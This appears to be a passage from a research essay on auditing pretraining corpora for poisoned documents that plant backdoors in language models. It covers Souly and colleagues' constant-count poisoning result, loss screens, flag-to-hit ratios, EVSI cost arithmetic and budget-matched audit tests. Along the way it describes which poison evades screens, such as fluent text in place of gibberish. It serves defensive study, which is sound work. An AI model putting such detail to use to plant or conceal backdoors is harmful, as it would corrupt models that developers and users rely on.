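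Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. They didn't check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor. Their largest model is also small by current standards, so applying the constant count to the largest models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

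A loss screen would easily catch the gibberish documents. Their tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model that has learned the attack would have an average loss of at least about 12 on those tokens. Fluent poisoned text would not have such a high minimum loss.

The constant number of poisoned documents also affects the choice of proxy. A small model can evidently learn the same backdoor as a large one, but only if its training data contains enough poisoned documents. A random twentieth of the corpus would contain about 12 of the 250, probably too few for a proxy to learn the attack.

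### One hit in 4,400 flags

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. The screen flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. If the corpus were ten times larger and still contained 250 poisoned documents, about one flagged document in 44,000 would be poisoned.

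This hypothetical screen is already very good. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents followed normal distributions with equal spread, their means would have to be 4.4 standard deviations apart. The table compares it with two published results, assuming that their rates carried over to a billion documents, and with a pair of screens:

| Screen | Documents flagged | Poisoned documents among them | Flags per hit |
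|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical screen | 1,000,000 | 225 | 4,400 |
| f-INE on instructions about Joe Biden | 200,000,000 | 150 | 1,300,000 |
| GAS on altered film reviews | 193,000 | 249 | 780 |
| Two hypothetical screens with independent errors | 1,200 | 202 | 6 |

The f-INE figures use Panda and colleagues' result for the top 20% of the ranking. GAS did far better, but it started from an input on which the attack had already succeeded.

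A second screen helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two scores based on the same model will probably flag many of the same unusual but harmless documents. If the second screen cleared only 90% of the first one's false alarms, about one remaining flag in 500 would be a hit.

### Whether to read a flagged document

Reading a flagged document is a small experiment, so EVSI can show whether it is worth the cost. Let p be the probability that the document is bad, V the harm avoided by finding it and c the cost of reading it. If the document would otherwise stay in the corpus, and the reader always recognises a bad one, reading is worthwhile when

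$$pV > c$$

If one flag in 4,400 is a hit and each inspection costs one dollar, a hit must be worth more than about $4,400 to justify inspection. Inspecting all the flags would cost about a million dollars and, at one minute each, take one person about eight years of full-time work.

The auditor could also delete flagged documents unread. If a clean document is worth d to the model, deletion has an expected loss of (1 − p)d, while keeping the document has an expected loss of pV. Reading avoids both losses, so

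$$\text{EVSI} = \min\big(pV,\; (1-p)\,d\big)$$

Suppose keeping a hit costs $10,000 and deleting a clean document costs one cent. Keeping a flagged document then has an expected loss of about $2.25, while deleting it costs a cent, so it isn't worth paying a dollar to read it. Deleting all million flagged documents would remove 0.1% of the corpus. Reading makes more sense for a small fine-tuning set, where each example is worth more, or when the screen tends to flag rare and useful documents.

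The cost of reading also determines how much computation a better score is worth. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, scoring the corpus once with the 7-billion-parameter model costs about $40,000, far less than reading a million documents. Adding one draw for expected influence would cost about $26,000 more. If the auditor planned to read every flag, the draw would pay for itself by removing 3% of the false alarms without losing any hits. Twenty draws would cost an extra $530,000 and would have to remove more than half of the false alarms.

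### The value of a hit depends on the others

The $4,400 threshold treats every hit as equally valuable, but removing one of 250 poisoned documents may change nothing. Suppose the attack fails once 100 or fewer remain. The first 149 removals then have no value on their own, and the 150th prevents all the harm. An auditor who reads a tenth of the flags will find about 22 poisoned documents, and removing only those would leave the attack intact. An auditor who reads all the flags will find 225, and removing them should stop the attack because only 25 would remain. Under these assumptions, the auditor should read all the flags if the attack would do more than a million dollars of harm, and otherwise none.

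Finding one poisoned document may instead lead to the rest, which would make the first hit worth almost as much as all 225. If the reader notices the trigger phrase, a text search can find every other document that contains it, including the 25 that the screen missed. If the trigger varies, the planted behaviour can still serve as the query for an influence estimate, a query that an auditor doesn't have without a known attack.

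In that case the auditor can read a random sample of the flags. On average, the auditor would read about 4,400 flags to reach the first hit, and would need to read about 13,300 for a 95% chance of at least one. Reading the larger sample would cost $13,300 instead of $1 million.

So far we have assumed that somebody poisoned the corpus. If the probability of that is only 1%, reading 13,300 flags has a 0.95% chance of exposing an attack, and is worthwhile if the attack would do more than about $1.4 million of harm. If the auditor recognises only one in ten of the poisoned documents they read, the same chance of success requires reading ten times as many flags, and the break-even harm rises to $14 million.

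### Comparing methods at equal cost

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by how much it improves pretraining decisions compared with cheaper methods given the same total budget, including the cost of discovery. In their view, a ranking of documents is useful mainly for the model that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can be used to filter new data.

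Matlin and colleagues propose a test in which researchers use attribution on one corpus to find a property of the data, turn it into a filter and apply the filter to a separate corpus. Competing methods, such as filtering by perplexity or with a classifier, get the same total budget, and whatever they save may go towards extra training data or trying different mixtures. Their position fails if filters derived from attribution do not outperform these methods on that budget. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments. They point out that the work on toxic text by Coalson and colleagues leaves open whether its method would beat a low-compute token classifier once the compute for EK-FAC is included.

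Comparing methods on equal budgets would be useful for audits too. Matlin and colleagues suggest, for example, capping human inspection at eight hours. At one document per minute, a reviewer could read 480 documents in that time, which would give the hypothetical screen about a 10% chance of a single hit. But their test measures performance on benchmarks, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. To test audit methods, researchers would have to plant poisoned documents and count how many each method finds on the same budget.
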